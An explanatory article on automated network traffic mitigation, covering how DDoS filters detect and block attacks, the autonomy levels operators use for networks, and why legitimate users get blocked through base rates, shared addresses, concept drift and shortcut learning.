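# AI in Network Traffic Management: How Automated Mitigation Fails and How Operators Keep Control

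## How automated traffic mitigation works

Automated traffic mitigation uses software to block, slow, divert or reroute network traffic without a person approving each action. Internet providers, mobile operators and cloud companies rely on it mainly against distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send traffic at once to overwhelm a target. They use closely related software to move load off busy links, adjust radio equipment and restore service after a fault. Some of this software uses machine learning, but much of it only compares a measurement with a limit set by an engineer. Failures of these simpler systems are evidence about fast, far-reaching automation in general, and only indirectly about AI.

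### The parts of a network

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry a source address and a destination address. Routers pass the packets from link to link. Operators handle addresses in contiguous groups called prefixes. For example, 203.0.113.0/24 is the group of 256 addresses that share their first 24 bits, and a /32 is a single address.

A router's work has two parts. The data plane forwards packets, often many millions a second, by looking up each destination in a table that the control plane builds. For routes between networks, the control plane uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which networks announce the addresses they can reach. When two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the more specific one, so a network that announces a /24 draws traffic away from a network that announces a larger prefix containing it. Both attack defences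 and route hijackers use this rule to divert traffic.

A mobile network also has a radio access network (RAN), made up of the base stations and controllers that connect phones, and behind it a core network that authenticates subscribers and links their sessions to the internet. Much of a modern core is software running in the operator's own data centres, so the operator can move part of it from a failing server to a healthy one.

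The network operations centre (NOC), the team and facility that monitor a network and respond to faults, follows all of this through telemetry, the measurements, logs and alarms that a network produces about its own operation. Automated mitigation uses the same telemetry, so a gap can mislead the software and the people supervising it at the same time.

### Which decisions software takes

In attack filtering, the best known case, software classifies packets or requests as hostile and removes or slows them. Load steering is more routine and happens many times a day, usually without anyone noticing. When one link or data centre fills up, a controller shifts some of the traffic to another. Fault recovery has been partly automatic for decades, because routers can hold a precomputed backup path and switch to it within tens of milliseconds of a link failure. Operators are now trying to automate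 the slower part of recovery, in which an engineer works out what broke.

A radio base station has hundreds of settings, including its beam direction, the load at which it hands phones to a neighbour and the hours when it can switch equipment off. Operators increasingly leave these to a radio access network (RAN) intelligent controller, a platform that runs small applications called rApps. TelecomTV's *Verizon adds AI smarts with Qualcomm’s RIC* describes such a controller in the commercial network of Verizon, the US operator. A Samsung rApp learns traffic patterns by place and time of day, sets a load threshold for each site, and switches cells off when load falls below it and on again when load returns. Verizon claimed average energy savings of 15% in field tests, and up to 35% per sector in quiet periods.

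In this arrangement, which engineers call a closed loop, the software measures, compares, acts and measures again. An attack filter has the same structure as the energy saver, but a badly chosen threshold in the filter can cut a business off from its customers, rather than just slow some phones' connections for a while.

### Why speed drives automation

The usual argument for fully automating mitigation is that attacks end before a person can act. Cloudflare (2026), which says its network protects more than a fifth of the web, gives the most quoted figures in its *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3*. Its systems mitigated 18.2 million network-layer attacks (floods of packets rather than web requests) between July and September, or one every 0.44 seconds. That was about three times as many as a year earlier. Of these attacks, 96% ended in under ten minutes and 98% stayed under 1 gigabit per second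 (Gbps), which is still enough to overwhelm a server or website.

Cloudflare (2026) reported that 90.6% of attacks in the first half of the year lasted under ten minutes, and that some record-breaking attacks lasted 35 seconds. It concluded that there is "no practical window for human intervention". Cloudflare sells always-on protection, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the figures mostly support it. Even the 4% of third-quarter attacks that lasted longer than ten minutes amount to roughly 7,900 a day on one company's network, too many for any team of analysts to approve each response.

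NETSCOUT, which sells DDoS defences to internet providers, counts attacks differently. Its *Attacks on Demand* (2026) records more than 9.1 million attacks in 209 countries and territories in the first half of 2026. Attacks of one minute or less rose from 1.6% to 3.1% of the total. The speed of the change is unclear because NETSCOUT's summary dates the lower figure to the second half of 2025, while Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), reporting on the same research, dates it to the second half of 2023. One likely cause is the default setting on DDoS-for-hire order forms, which Help Net Security says was a single 60-second attack at every service the researchers reviewed.

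The two sets of numbers are compatible, since one gives the share lasting under ten minutes and the other the share lasting under one, but they describe different populations. Cloudflare counts what its own systems mitigated for its own customers. If those systems mistook a burst of genuine visitors for a flood, the burst is included in the 18.2 million. NETSCOUT counts observed attacks whether or not anyone stopped them, so its data, unlike Cloudflare's, can be used to measure how often providers act, which was 23.12% of the time. Providers often protect shared infrastructure first and sell protection to individual customers as a separate service, which leaves most observed attacks to run their course.

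Any count of attacks also depends on the vendor's alert thresholds. DigiCert's annual report on its own DDoS protection service gives a monthly average of 2,499 attacks for 2025, down 80% from 12,501 in 2024, while Cloudflare's count more than doubled. DigiCert attributes part of the fall to a programme in which its staff retuned customers' alert thresholds to allow for traffic growth and sudden surges of real visitors. Attack durations are also imprecise. NETSCOUT's vice-president for Africa told ITWeb's *NETSCOUT highlights how AI is lowering African DDOS attack barriers* (2026) that mitigation and detection capability both influence how long an attack lasts. The article lists incidents of 17 to 30 hours at African mobile carriers.

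Many attacks, probably most, end within minutes, and a large provider faces too many for people to approve each response. This is a reason to automate some kind of action, but it is little basis for deciding how drastic that action should be.

### Dynamic reliance and the autonomy levels

Operators commonly adjust how much they rely on automation as conditions change, an arrangement called dynamic reliance. In a quiet week, the system might only send alerts and leave the decisions to an engineer. During an attack, the same system blocks traffic without waiting for approval, so the operator depends on it most when staff have the least time to check it.

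Operators can also come to rely entirely on automation without deciding to. Early in 2025, an 18-day campaign of about 13.5 million attacks struck Cloudflare and customers of its Magic Transit service. According to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (2026), its systems mitigated the attacks automatically, and staff "only discovered the campaign" while preparing a quarterly report. Cloudflare presents this as proof of how well its defences work, and it may be, but software also made millions of enforcement decisions without anyone noticing that the attacks were part of a campaign. In its account of the campaign, Cloudflare calls the systems automatic but does not say whether any of them learns, so the episode is evidence about reliance on automation, not specifically about AI.

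TM Forum, an association of telecom companies that began its Autonomous Networks Project in 2019, grades networks from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much work the operator has handed over to automation. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* lists the five things TM Forum scores: awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and intent, the goal the other four serve. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile standards, divides the same tasks between people and machines in a table that iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces. The level names below are TM Forum's; 3GPP uses different names for some levels.

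| Level | Name | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | Partial | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | High | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | System | System |

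TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) specifies that a level can describe a whole network or only part of one. An operator that announces "Level 4" normally means Level 4 for certain scenarios. A system at a low level can still act quickly and without supervision, since TM Forum's description of Level 2 includes closed loops that run on statically configured rules. For example, a filter that blocks an address in five seconds, using a rule someone wrote three years ago, would fit Level 2. In the table's terms, a person made that decision when they wrote the rule, long before the attack.

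### Where operators stood in late 2026

Operators plan more autonomy than they have deployed. Serberis (2024), in *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, counted fourteen operators that had announced plans to reach Level 4 in some of their operations by 2025. In a survey for IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, only 6% of operators described their own networks as highly autonomous, and 19% said they had embedded AI in three or more network functions. *From automation to autonomy* (2026), an overview by the supplier Red Hat, describes most operators as starting at Level 2, moving to Level 3 and aiming for higher levels.

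In the autumn's largest announcement, Verizon and the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson said in November 2026 that they planned to roll out Ericsson's Intelligent Controller nationwide that year. Verizon will use the platform to run rApps from both companies in its radio network. One rApp adjusts the coverage of antenna arrays around the clock without human involvement. In the field, it raised downlink throughput by up to 8.9% and uplink throughput by up to 8%. Verizon has also used the controller to move fixed wireless customers from 4G to 5G connections without staff stepping in when a handover fails. The companies describe the new rApps as steps towards Level 4, so Verizon does not yet claim to have reached it. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) lists smaller efforts from the same week, such as a pre-commercial trial in which Ethio Telecom and ZTE used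 AI to schedule radio beams and measured 11% more 4G capacity.

Fault recovery is at an earlier stage. Telstra, the Australian operator, ran a proof of concept in a live cloud environment that hosts network functions. Its supplier, Red Hat (2026), reports that the software detected an unplanned infrastructure outage and moved critical applications to healthy equipment in minutes, whereas an engineer often spends hours on diagnosis alone. An AI agent (a later section covers language-model agents) chose the remedy, and a conventional automation tool carried it out under preset permissions and kept an audit trail. Red Hat concludes that fully autonomous networks are "practical and achievable". One successful recovery, reported by a company that sells the components, supports the claim that such a system can work. It does not show how often the system would choose the wrong remedy, and Red Hat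 gives no failure rate.

Attack filtering is more mature than these projects. Cloudflare and its competitors already run it without human intervention against thousands of attacks an hour, and the steps are much the same across suppliers.

### One attack through the loop

Suppose an online shop sits at 203.0.113.10 behind a 500 megabit per second (Mbps) connection. It normally receives 40 Mbps, or 6,250 packets a second. Someone orders a DNS amplification attack on it. DNS is the system that translates names into addresses, and the attacker sends small queries to open DNS servers with the shop's address forged as the sender, so that the much larger replies go to the shop. They arrive at 800 Mbps: 100,000 packets a second of 1,000 bytes each. By Cloudflare's figures this is an ordinary attack, and it is more than the line can carry. (The numbers are invented, the mechanisms standard.)

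**Telemetry.** Routers cannot copy every packet to an analyser, so they sample, here one packet in a thousand. Each second yields about 100 samples of attack traffic and six of legitimate traffic. With *k* samples, the relative error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√*k*, so one second of sampling gives an error of 10% for the attack and 40% for legitimate traffic. A longer sampling window makes the estimate more accurate but delays it. Reporting can add further delay. Some routers forward each sampled packet at once, while others bundle samples into flow records, one per conversation, and send them when a timer runs out. With a sixty-second timer, an attack of the default length on the order form would end before the timer ran out.

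**Features.** The software uses the samples to compute numbers, called features, for each destination and time window. Over ten seconds it collects about 1,060 samples for the shop's address, which implies about 106,000 packets a second. About 94% of the samples come from port 53, which DNS servers use to send replies. Another common feature is the entropy of the source addresses, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of packets from source *i*. The entropy is zero when one source sends all the packets and high when thousands send equal amounts.

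**Score and threshold.** A detector reduces the features to a score, such as the distance from normal in standard deviations, *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ. If the shop's usual rate is μ = 6,250 packets a second with a standard deviation of σ = 1,500, the attack scores about 67. The operator sets a threshold above which the system acts. This threshold determines the balance between false positives (legitimate traffic classified as an attack) and false negatives (attack traffic classified as legitimate), which the next section discusses. Many operators also require the score to stay high for two or three windows in a row, and set the level for ending a response below the level for starting one, so that the filter does not repeatedly switch on and off. Operators often apply dynamic reliance here by setting a lower threshold that alerts the NOC and a higher one that triggers action.

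**Choice of action.** The mildest option is a rate limit, but it can also drop legitimate traffic. If the system capped all traffic to the shop at 400 Mbps without distinguishing good packets from bad, it would drop 440 of the 840 Mbps arriving, including just over half of the customers' packets. A challenge is more selective. It requires the sender to run a small script or return a cryptographic value, which a real browser does and a crude attack program does not. Challenges fail in this case because the attack packets come from genuine DNS servers answering queries that appear to come from the shop.

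Dropping only the packets that match a description works better. A rule that discards packets from port 53 to 203.0.113.10 removes the flood without blocking web customers. But if the shop's own server looks up names through an outside DNS server, the rule also blocks those answers, because they come from port 53 too, and the shop's payment system may stop working. Limiting the rule to packets longer than 600 bytes would spare most ordinary answers.

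Larger or more confusing attacks require diverting the shop's traffic to a scrubbing centre, which has enough capacity to take in the whole flood, filter it and return the remainder through a tunnel. The scrubbing provider attracts the traffic by announcing a more specific prefix in BGP. Most networks ignore announcements for prefixes smaller than a /24, so traffic to the other 255 addresses in the shop's /24 is usually diverted too. The last resort is blackholing, which discards all traffic addressed to the shop. This takes the shop offline, as the attacker intended, but protects the other customers on the same links.

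**Distribution.** The chosen action has to reach the routers where the flood enters. For a rule with several conditions, operators usually use Flowspec, an extension of BGP that distributes filtering rules to many routers within seconds. One part of a Flowspec announcement identifies the traffic by destination, source, protocol, ports, packet length and a few other fields. The other part specifies the action, such as limiting the traffic to a given rate (a rate of zero drops it) or redirecting it to a scrubber. Each router that accepts the announcement installs the rule in its forwarding hardware, where space is limited. As a safeguard, routers by default accept a rule only from the source that also supplies their best route to the destination, so that a network can filter only traffic bound for itself. Operators can relax this check for a central controller. Flowspec can spread a faulty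 rule just as quickly, as it did in CenturyLink's outage of August 2020, a failure of conventional automation that the section on faults describes.

Blackholing is simpler. The shop's provider announces the single address 203.0.113.10/32 to its neighbours with an agreed tag, and routers that honour the tag send packets for that address to an interface that discards them. Nearly every router can do this because it uses the ordinary forwarding table. However, that table matches packets only by destination, so blackholing discards customers' orders along with the DNS replies.

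**Expiry.** An operator or an automated system has to remove the rule when the attack ends. BGP has no built-in timer for this, so an announcement stands until its sender withdraws it or the session between the routers breaks. The controller therefore has to work out when the attack is over, which is difficult because a successful filter removes the traffic that would show it. Counters on the filtering router help, if the router reports them, but if a neighbouring network is doing the blackholing, the shop's provider cannot see the flood. Many systems lift the rule after a set period and restore it for longer if the flood returns. A period that is too short repeatedly exposes the shop to the attack, while one that is too long leaves it without DNS answers, or offline, after the attack has ended.

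### Fixed thresholds, learned baselines and trained classifiers

If a system uses machine learning, it does so in the scoring step. The oldest method instead uses a fixed threshold set by an engineer, such as counting more than 50,000 packets a second to one address as an attack. This requires only a packet count and some knowledge of how much traffic the protected service can handle, and anyone can later see why the rule fired. But traffic changes, so someone has to keep revising the threshold, as DigiCert's staff did.

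Fixed per-address limits can also miss carpet-bombing attacks, in which the sender spreads traffic over many addresses in a prefix. Across the 256 addresses of a /24, the flood in the example comes to about 390 packets a second per address, far below the limit, but the shared link still carries 800 Mbps. NETSCOUT found carpet bombing in 4.54% of attacks in the first half of 2026, and DigiCert found it in 17.39% of those it handled in 2025. The difference probably reflects different customers and definitions. Counting traffic per prefix as well as per address restores detection, but there is still no single victim to protect, and Help Net Security notes that broad blocking can then disrupt customers across the whole range.

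A learned baseline replaces the manually set value with one that software estimates from past traffic. A simple version updates the expected rate after each window by μₜ = (1 − α)μₜ₋₁ + α*x*ₜ, where *x*ₜ is the latest measurement and α, a small fraction, sets how quickly older measurements lose influence. Better versions keep a separate expected rate for each hour of the week. The method needs some weeks of reasonably attack-free telemetry for every service it protects. It detects unusual traffic, including legitimate surges such as those caused by a product launch.

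Trained classifiers are meant to distinguish attack traffic from legitimate traffic, which baselines fail to do. Engineers label examples of both and fit a model that maps a set of features to a probability of attack. The model can combine weak signals that no single threshold would catch, such as a slightly odd packet size and a slightly odd mix of sources. It also has the most demanding data requirements. The labelled examples must come from networks like the one it will protect, and the features in operation must match those in training. A model trained on complete packet records will do poorly on a sample of one packet in a thousand. Labels often come from an older detector, and the new model then learns that detector's mistakes.

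Operators commonly layer all three methods, with fixed limits as a backstop, baselines for most services, and classifiers where blocking legitimate traffic would do serious harm. When the system blocks the wrong traffic, operators need logs from every layer to determine whether a learned component was responsible.

### What delay costs

The gain from speed is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let an attack last for a time *T*, and let mitigation start after a delay *L*. The target is exposed for *L*, or for the whole attack if the attack ends first, so the unprotected share of the attack is

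min(1, *L*/*T*).

The delay, *L*, is the sum of the durations of the steps above. For the shop, it is 25 seconds: two seconds for samples to arrive, two ten-second windows for detection and confirmation, and three seconds to distribute the rule. The table compares this with a filter that sits permanently in the traffic's path and reacts in two seconds, and with two arrangements in which a person approves the action. The vendors report these durations.

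| Attack duration *T* | *L* = 2 s (filter in path) | *L* = 25 s (automatic rule) | *L* = 5 min (engineer on shift) | *L* = 15 min (engineer on call) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 s (some record attacks, Cloudflare) | 6% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 s (default of DDoS-for-hire services) | 3% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.58 min (median for 2025, DigiCert) | 0.4% | 5% | 66% | 100% |
| 28.67 min (mean for 2025, DigiCert) | 0.1% | 1% | 17% | 52% |
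| 49.7 h (longest Mirai botnet attack of Q3 2026, Cloudflare) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even a fully automatic system responds late to the shortest attacks if it works from sampled telemetry. A person who takes 15 minutes to respond to the longest attacks loses almost nothing and can use the time to choose a narrower rule.

DigiCert's mean is nearly four times its median, which means that a minority of long attacks accounts for most of the time under attack. This affects how to interpret a figure like Cloudflare's 96%. If a network faces nine five-minute attacks and one four-hour attack, an engineer who needs fifteen minutes to respond misses the nine short ones entirely. On average, 91% of each attack's duration goes unprotected, but only 60 of the 285 total minutes do, or 21%. A trading platform that fails after thirty seconds of disruption should care about the 91%, while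 a service whose users can try again later might reasonably accept the 21% and keep a person in the loop.

The formula assumes that the attack does not change. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* describes a campaign that used four types of attack in three minutes and adjusted after each response by the defender. If the defence must detect the attack again after every change, *T* is the average duration of each type, 45 seconds. With *L* = 25 seconds, the exposed share is then 56%, compared with 14% for a single three-minute attack.

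It also assumes that harm ends when the traffic is filtered, an assumption sometimes built into vendors' own statistics. Vercara (2026), DigiCert's DDoS protection business, credits its service with avoiding about 949 hours of downtime across 2,681 attacks in February 2026. That is about 21 minutes per attack, the average duration of the attacks themselves. The claim holds only if every attack would have caused an outage for its full duration and mitigation began immediately. Real outages can be shorter than the attack or much longer. Cloudflare reports that a brief burst can leave routing instability and application failures that take hours or days to clear. Wes (2026), in *[DEEP RESEARCH] The Attack Ended Before the Escalation Did* suggests measuring recovery more accurately by running an artificial login or purchase throughout a test and comparing when the provider declares mitigation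 active with when the transaction works again.

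## How legitimate traffic comes to be blocked

*A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) notes that several standard methods of detecting DDoS attacks score above 99% accuracy on public benchmarks of clean traffic, and that few researchers have studied such models inside a large internet provider. A provider that deploys one may still find that most of the users it blocks are legitimate, because legitimate users vastly outnumber attackers.

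### The base rate

Suppose 10 million addresses send traffic to a provider's customers in a day, and 0.1% of them are hostile. The provider's classifier flags 99% of the hostile addresses, but it also flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). The software blocks every flagged address.

| | Hostile | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,900 | 49,950 | 59,850 |
| Allowed | 100 | 9,940,050 | 9,940,150 |
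| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9,900 of the 59,850 blocked addresses, or about 16.5%, are hostile. This share is the filter's precision. Its accuracy, the share of all addresses it classifies correctly, is 99.5%, but a filter that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the base rate (the hostile share of all addresses), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. A share π*d* of all addresses is hostile and blocked, and a share (1 − π)*f* is legitimate and blocked, so

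precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

When π is small, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate, *f*. In the example, perfect detection would raise precision only to 16.7%, while cutting *f* to 0.05% would raise it to 66.5%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small site with one security officer, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so that 2 in every 100,000 records come from an intrusion. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop looking at them. He assumed these frequencies and called them subjective, but his conclusion that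 false alarms limit a detector's usefulness holds wherever attacks are rare. Automated mitigation acts on false alarms that an officer might ignore, and so cuts off the users who caused them.

The base rate rises during an attack. If four million hostile addresses joined the 10 million in the example, precision would rise to about 99%. This is a statistical argument for dynamic reliance, since an operator that blocks automatically only during attacks acts when a flagged address is most likely to be hostile. But the filter would still block the same 49,950 legitimate addresses.

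Real false-positive rates may be much higher than 0.5%. Nokia's *Stopping DDoS is easy* says that organisations with older products have accepted rates of 5–10% for twenty years. Nokia sells a competing product, cites no data and does not explain what the percentages measure. If 5% means one legitimate address in twenty, the filter in the example would block 499,500 legitimate addresses, and its precision would be 1.9%.

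### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether 16.5% is good enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a given address is hostile, *C*_FP the cost of blocking a legitimate address and *C*_FN the cost of letting a hostile one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_FP, and allowing has an expected cost of *pC*_FN. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C*_FP < *pC*_FN, which rearranges to

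*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

If blocking a legitimate user costs as much as admitting an attacker, the operator should block any user who is more than 50% likely to be an attacker. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that when hackers are rare, a user flagged by even a good detector may still be more likely innocent than guilty. Acting on every alert is then expensive, but ignoring all of them makes the detector useless.

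Suppose a mobile operator rates the harm of blocking a legitimate address at 1 unit and the harm of missing a hostile one at 10. These harm values, and those for emergency calls below, are invented. Blocking does less expected harm than not blocking when the probability that an address is hostile exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%. The operator should therefore block a group of addresses that are hostile with probability 16.5%, even though most of them are legitimate.

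Suppose that one legitimate user in 10,000 needs to make an emergency call during the block, and that the operator assigns a million units of harm to a failed emergency call. The average harm of a false positive becomes 1 + 1,000,000/10,000 = 101 units. The threshold rises to 101/111, or 91%, so the operator should leave the same addresses alone or choose a milder action. A rare but severe harm can therefore determine the decision. If the operator can route emergency calls around the filter, the threshold falls back to 9.1%.

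*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) proposes a design for gateways that protect connected devices. The gateway would treat a model's output as one risk signal when choosing whether to send an alert, limit the traffic rate, block traffic temporarily or refer the case to an administrator. Medical monitors and industrial controllers would get stricter safeguards against wrongful blocking. The paper reports no measurements, so it does not test how well the design works.

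During an attack, the threshold should also fall as the link fills, because one more hostile sender does little damage to a link with spare capacity and a great deal to one that is nearly full. A milder action lowers *C*_FP. If a challenge stops attackers and causes a real visitor only 0.05 units of annoyance, it is worth using whenever the probability that a sender is hostile exceeds about 0.5%.

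A classifier's score of 0.9 often doesn't correspond to a 90% chance of attack, because research datasets contain a much higher proportion of attacks than live traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), for example, trains detectors on 80,000 benign traffic flows and about 41,000 hostile ones. If a model trained on equal numbers of each gives an address a 99% probability of attack, the odds are 99 to 1 under the training mix. If only 0.1% of live addresses are hostile, the operator has to multiply those odds by 0.001/0.999, which gives a probability of about 9%. An operator that skips this correction will block the address even though it is probably legitimate.

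### Sudden surges of real users

A detector that uses a learned baseline also flags surges of real customers. If a sale triples the usual traffic of the online shop in the previous section, the score is *z* = (18,750 − 6,250)/1,500 ≈ 8.3, and a detector that acts at *z* = 5 will treat the customers as an attack. Raising the threshold to 10 would let them through, but the detector would miss floods that add as many as 15,000 packets a second to the usual traffic. Staff can raise the threshold before a planned sale and lower it afterwards, but they cannot do this for a news story that sends thousands of people to the site in a few minutes.

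Attacks also change how legitimate users behave. *Down the Black Hole* (Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues, 2019) points out that clients send more connection requests when an overloaded server does not answer. Legitimate traffic then starts to resemble the attack.

These retries expose a weakness in how vendors test their filters. Nokia runs each new filtering rule against recorded attacks and samples of ordinary "peacetime" traffic. It deploys the rule only if the rule stops more attack traffic without blocking more of the peacetime sample. This is better than testing on attacks alone, but peacetime samples are unlikely to contain many customers repeatedly trying to reach a failing server.

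Nokia cites a Microsoft 365 outage as an example of a damaging response to an attack. An attacker reportedly sent a flood of connection requests, and the defence stopped it but also dropped a significant share of customers' traffic. Nokia says the response caused more trouble than the attack. The case shows that an imprecise response can harm customers, but Nokia does not identify the software that selected the traffic to drop, so its account does not establish whether a learned model was at fault.

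Challenges work well against surges on websites, but mobile apps and programs that call a service directly often cannot complete them. Cloudflare's *Override examples*, a guide for customers who need to adjust its automatic rules, suggests challenging suspicious browser traffic and blocking other suspicious traffic. Under that policy, challenges help a shop less if its customers mostly use its app instead of its website.

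### Many subscribers behind one address

Many filters count requests per address, as if each address belonged to one user. But internet providers ran short of IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind, of which only about 4.3 billion exist. Providers therefore use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT) to put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one public address, usually without the subscribers' knowledge. If 500 subscribers each send a website one request every two minutes, the site receives 250 requests a minute from one address. A limit of 200 a minute would slow or block all 500, although none of them did anything unusual. Employees who share a company's virtual private network (VPN) can have the same problem, as Cloudflare noted when it began to detect shared addresses.

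In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed measured the effect on Cloudflare's network. The median share of requests that looked automated was almost the same for CGNAT addresses (4.8%) as for others (4.7%), and the mean was lower (7% against 13.1%). Cloudflare's customers nevertheless rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often. Cloudflare's bot detector, a trained model, did not show this bias. The likely cause was the customers' own rate limits and firewall rules, so conventional automation apparently did more harm here than machine learning. However, the comparison depends on the same model's estimates of which requests were automated.

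This kind of error affects some regions more than others. Registries gave the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago, and providers in Africa and South Asia have to fit more users behind each address. Giotsas and Fayed also found more distinct types of browser and device per address in Africa than on other continents. A filter that wrongly blocked the same share of addresses everywhere would therefore cut off more people per mistake in Africa.

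They propose a second classifier that recognises shared addresses, so that operators can set higher limits for those addresses. They labelled more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 ordinary ones, using traced network routes, public address records and lists of VPN services. The model examines a day of web requests and relies mainly on how varied they are, because thousands of people use more kinds of device and visit more unrelated sites than one busy machine does. It classified 98% of addresses correctly in a test on prefixes excluded from its training data.

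Higher limits also help an attacker who shares the address. Most of the classifier's errors were VPN and proxy addresses mislabeled as CGNAT, and an operator would set the limits for those too high. Counting requests per browser session avoids this trade-off, but a filter that sees only packet headers cannot identify sessions.

### Unusual but valid applications

Some legitimate software breaks the conventions that filters use to recognize normal traffic. Cloudflare's guide lists old applications, faulty client programs and internet services whose traffic has odd patterns or violates protocol rules. Attack tools often produce similar traffic, because their authors also implement only as much of a protocol as they need. A company can block its own customers this way if a DDoS rule flags requests from its mobile app as suspicious.

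To fix such a false positive, staff find the responsible rule in the logs and lower its sensitivity in steps, from high to medium, low or "essentially off". They can also set the rule to record matching traffic without blocking it. Cloudflare says the change takes effect within one or two minutes. But the blocking continues until someone notices it, and a less sensitive rule will miss smaller attacks.

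Customers on Cloudflare's advanced plan can avoid part of this trade-off by using two settings for the same rule. One blocks traffic at low sensitivity, when the evidence is strong, and the other only logs traffic at high sensitivity. Before making the filter stricter, staff can check the logs to see whether the extra traffic it would block is legitimate. The blocking setting has to come first because the system stops at the first setting that matches. If the logging setting came first, it would also match the traffic that should be blocked, and that traffic would only be logged.

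Cloudflare also varies the action with its confidence, in line with the cost formula. High-confidence rules block traffic, while low-confidence rules issue a challenge or close the connection. The milder responses let some attacks through, and the guide describes how customers can switch to blocking when they are not enough.

Allow-lists, which exempt known good traffic from filtering, are a more direct remedy. A shop could exempt its payment processor. But someone has to keep the list current, and an attacker who can forge an exempt address also gets through. Nawrocki and colleagues found another limit when they examined computers that networks had blackholed. Servers received traffic on a few stable ports, so an operator could list what to let through. On home users' computers, the busiest port changed almost every day. Among the machines with enough data to classify, the researchers counted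 about 4,000 such clients and only 1,000 servers. Allow-lists may therefore protect businesses with predictable traffic but do little for households.

### Traffic that drifts away from the training data

A classifier that worked well at launch can start to block legitimate users when their traffic no longer resembles the traffic it was trained on. This may happen after a software update alters packet sizes, a company moves its files to a cloud service, or people take up a new video app. Researchers call this change concept drift.

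*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how traffic changes in a working enterprise network. Over a two-month study, 1,357 of the 42,875 flows sampled in the second month, or 3.2%, had shifted from the first. The researchers consider this reassuringly small because staff need to relabel only the shifted flows, but it may matter more for a filter that blocks automatically. If the filter wrongly blocked a fifth of the shifted flows, this alone would add about 0.6 percentage points to its false-positive rate, more than doubling the 0.5% in the earlier example. The researchers also note that a system migration or a large business change can shift much more traffic at once.

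Retraining needs new labels from skilled staff. The researchers' tool, DriftXpert, reduces this work by picking out the changed flows. Its average recall (the share of cases found) was 84% and 82% in two test scenarios. Average precision was only 50% in one scenario and 82% in the other, so staff might spend considerable time on flows that had not changed. The tool also missed some drift, and the filter would keep misjudging that traffic.

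Another approach is to choose features that change slowly. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly neglected which features stay useful over time. It proposes features that describe groups of machines that communicate with each other, because an attack should disturb these groups differently than ordinary users' varied activity does. This could reduce the need for retraining, but a filter has to observe many conversations before it can detect a group, which takes time during a short attack.

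A model can also fail when the operator moves it to a different network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews tests of detectors trained on one dataset and tried on another. In one comparison of three industrial datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell by up to 30 percentage points. Missed attacks can lower the score as well as false positives, so the drop does not show how many legitimate users the model would block on a new network. It does suggest that operators should not rely on a vendor's benchmark score without testing the model on their own traffic. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that researchers still seldom run tests across datasets.

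Real traffic would be the best test, but it is difficult to label. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, describes MAWIFlow, a benchmark with traffic samples from 2011 to 2021. The traffic changes naturally over that period, but because of privacy constraints, no one can fully establish which flows were attacks. Researchers who want reliable labels usually generate both the attacks and the normal traffic themselves.

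### Models that learn accidental features of a dataset

Attack and normal traffic that researchers generate in a laboratory can differ in ways that have nothing to do with attacks. A model that relies on such a difference, called a shortcut, will score well on test data from the same laboratory but fail elsewhere.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, showed how this had happened in several published models. Their tool, Trustee, takes a model too complex to read and derives a small decision tree that reproduces most of its decisions. They first applied it to a neural network that identified VPN traffic from the first 784 bytes of each session, with reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. A tree with three tests, each on a single byte, matched all the network's decisions.

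The bytes had no connection with VPNs. Records of ordinary traffic in the dataset began with an Ethernet header, which carries hardware addresses, while about 90% of the VPN records lacked one. Byte 49 was therefore a protocol number in most of the VPN records and part of a hardware address in the others. The neural network did just as well when the researchers altered the three bytes in the decision tree, because it had other shortcuts, but its F1 score fell from 0.955 to 0.398 when they altered the first 128 bytes.

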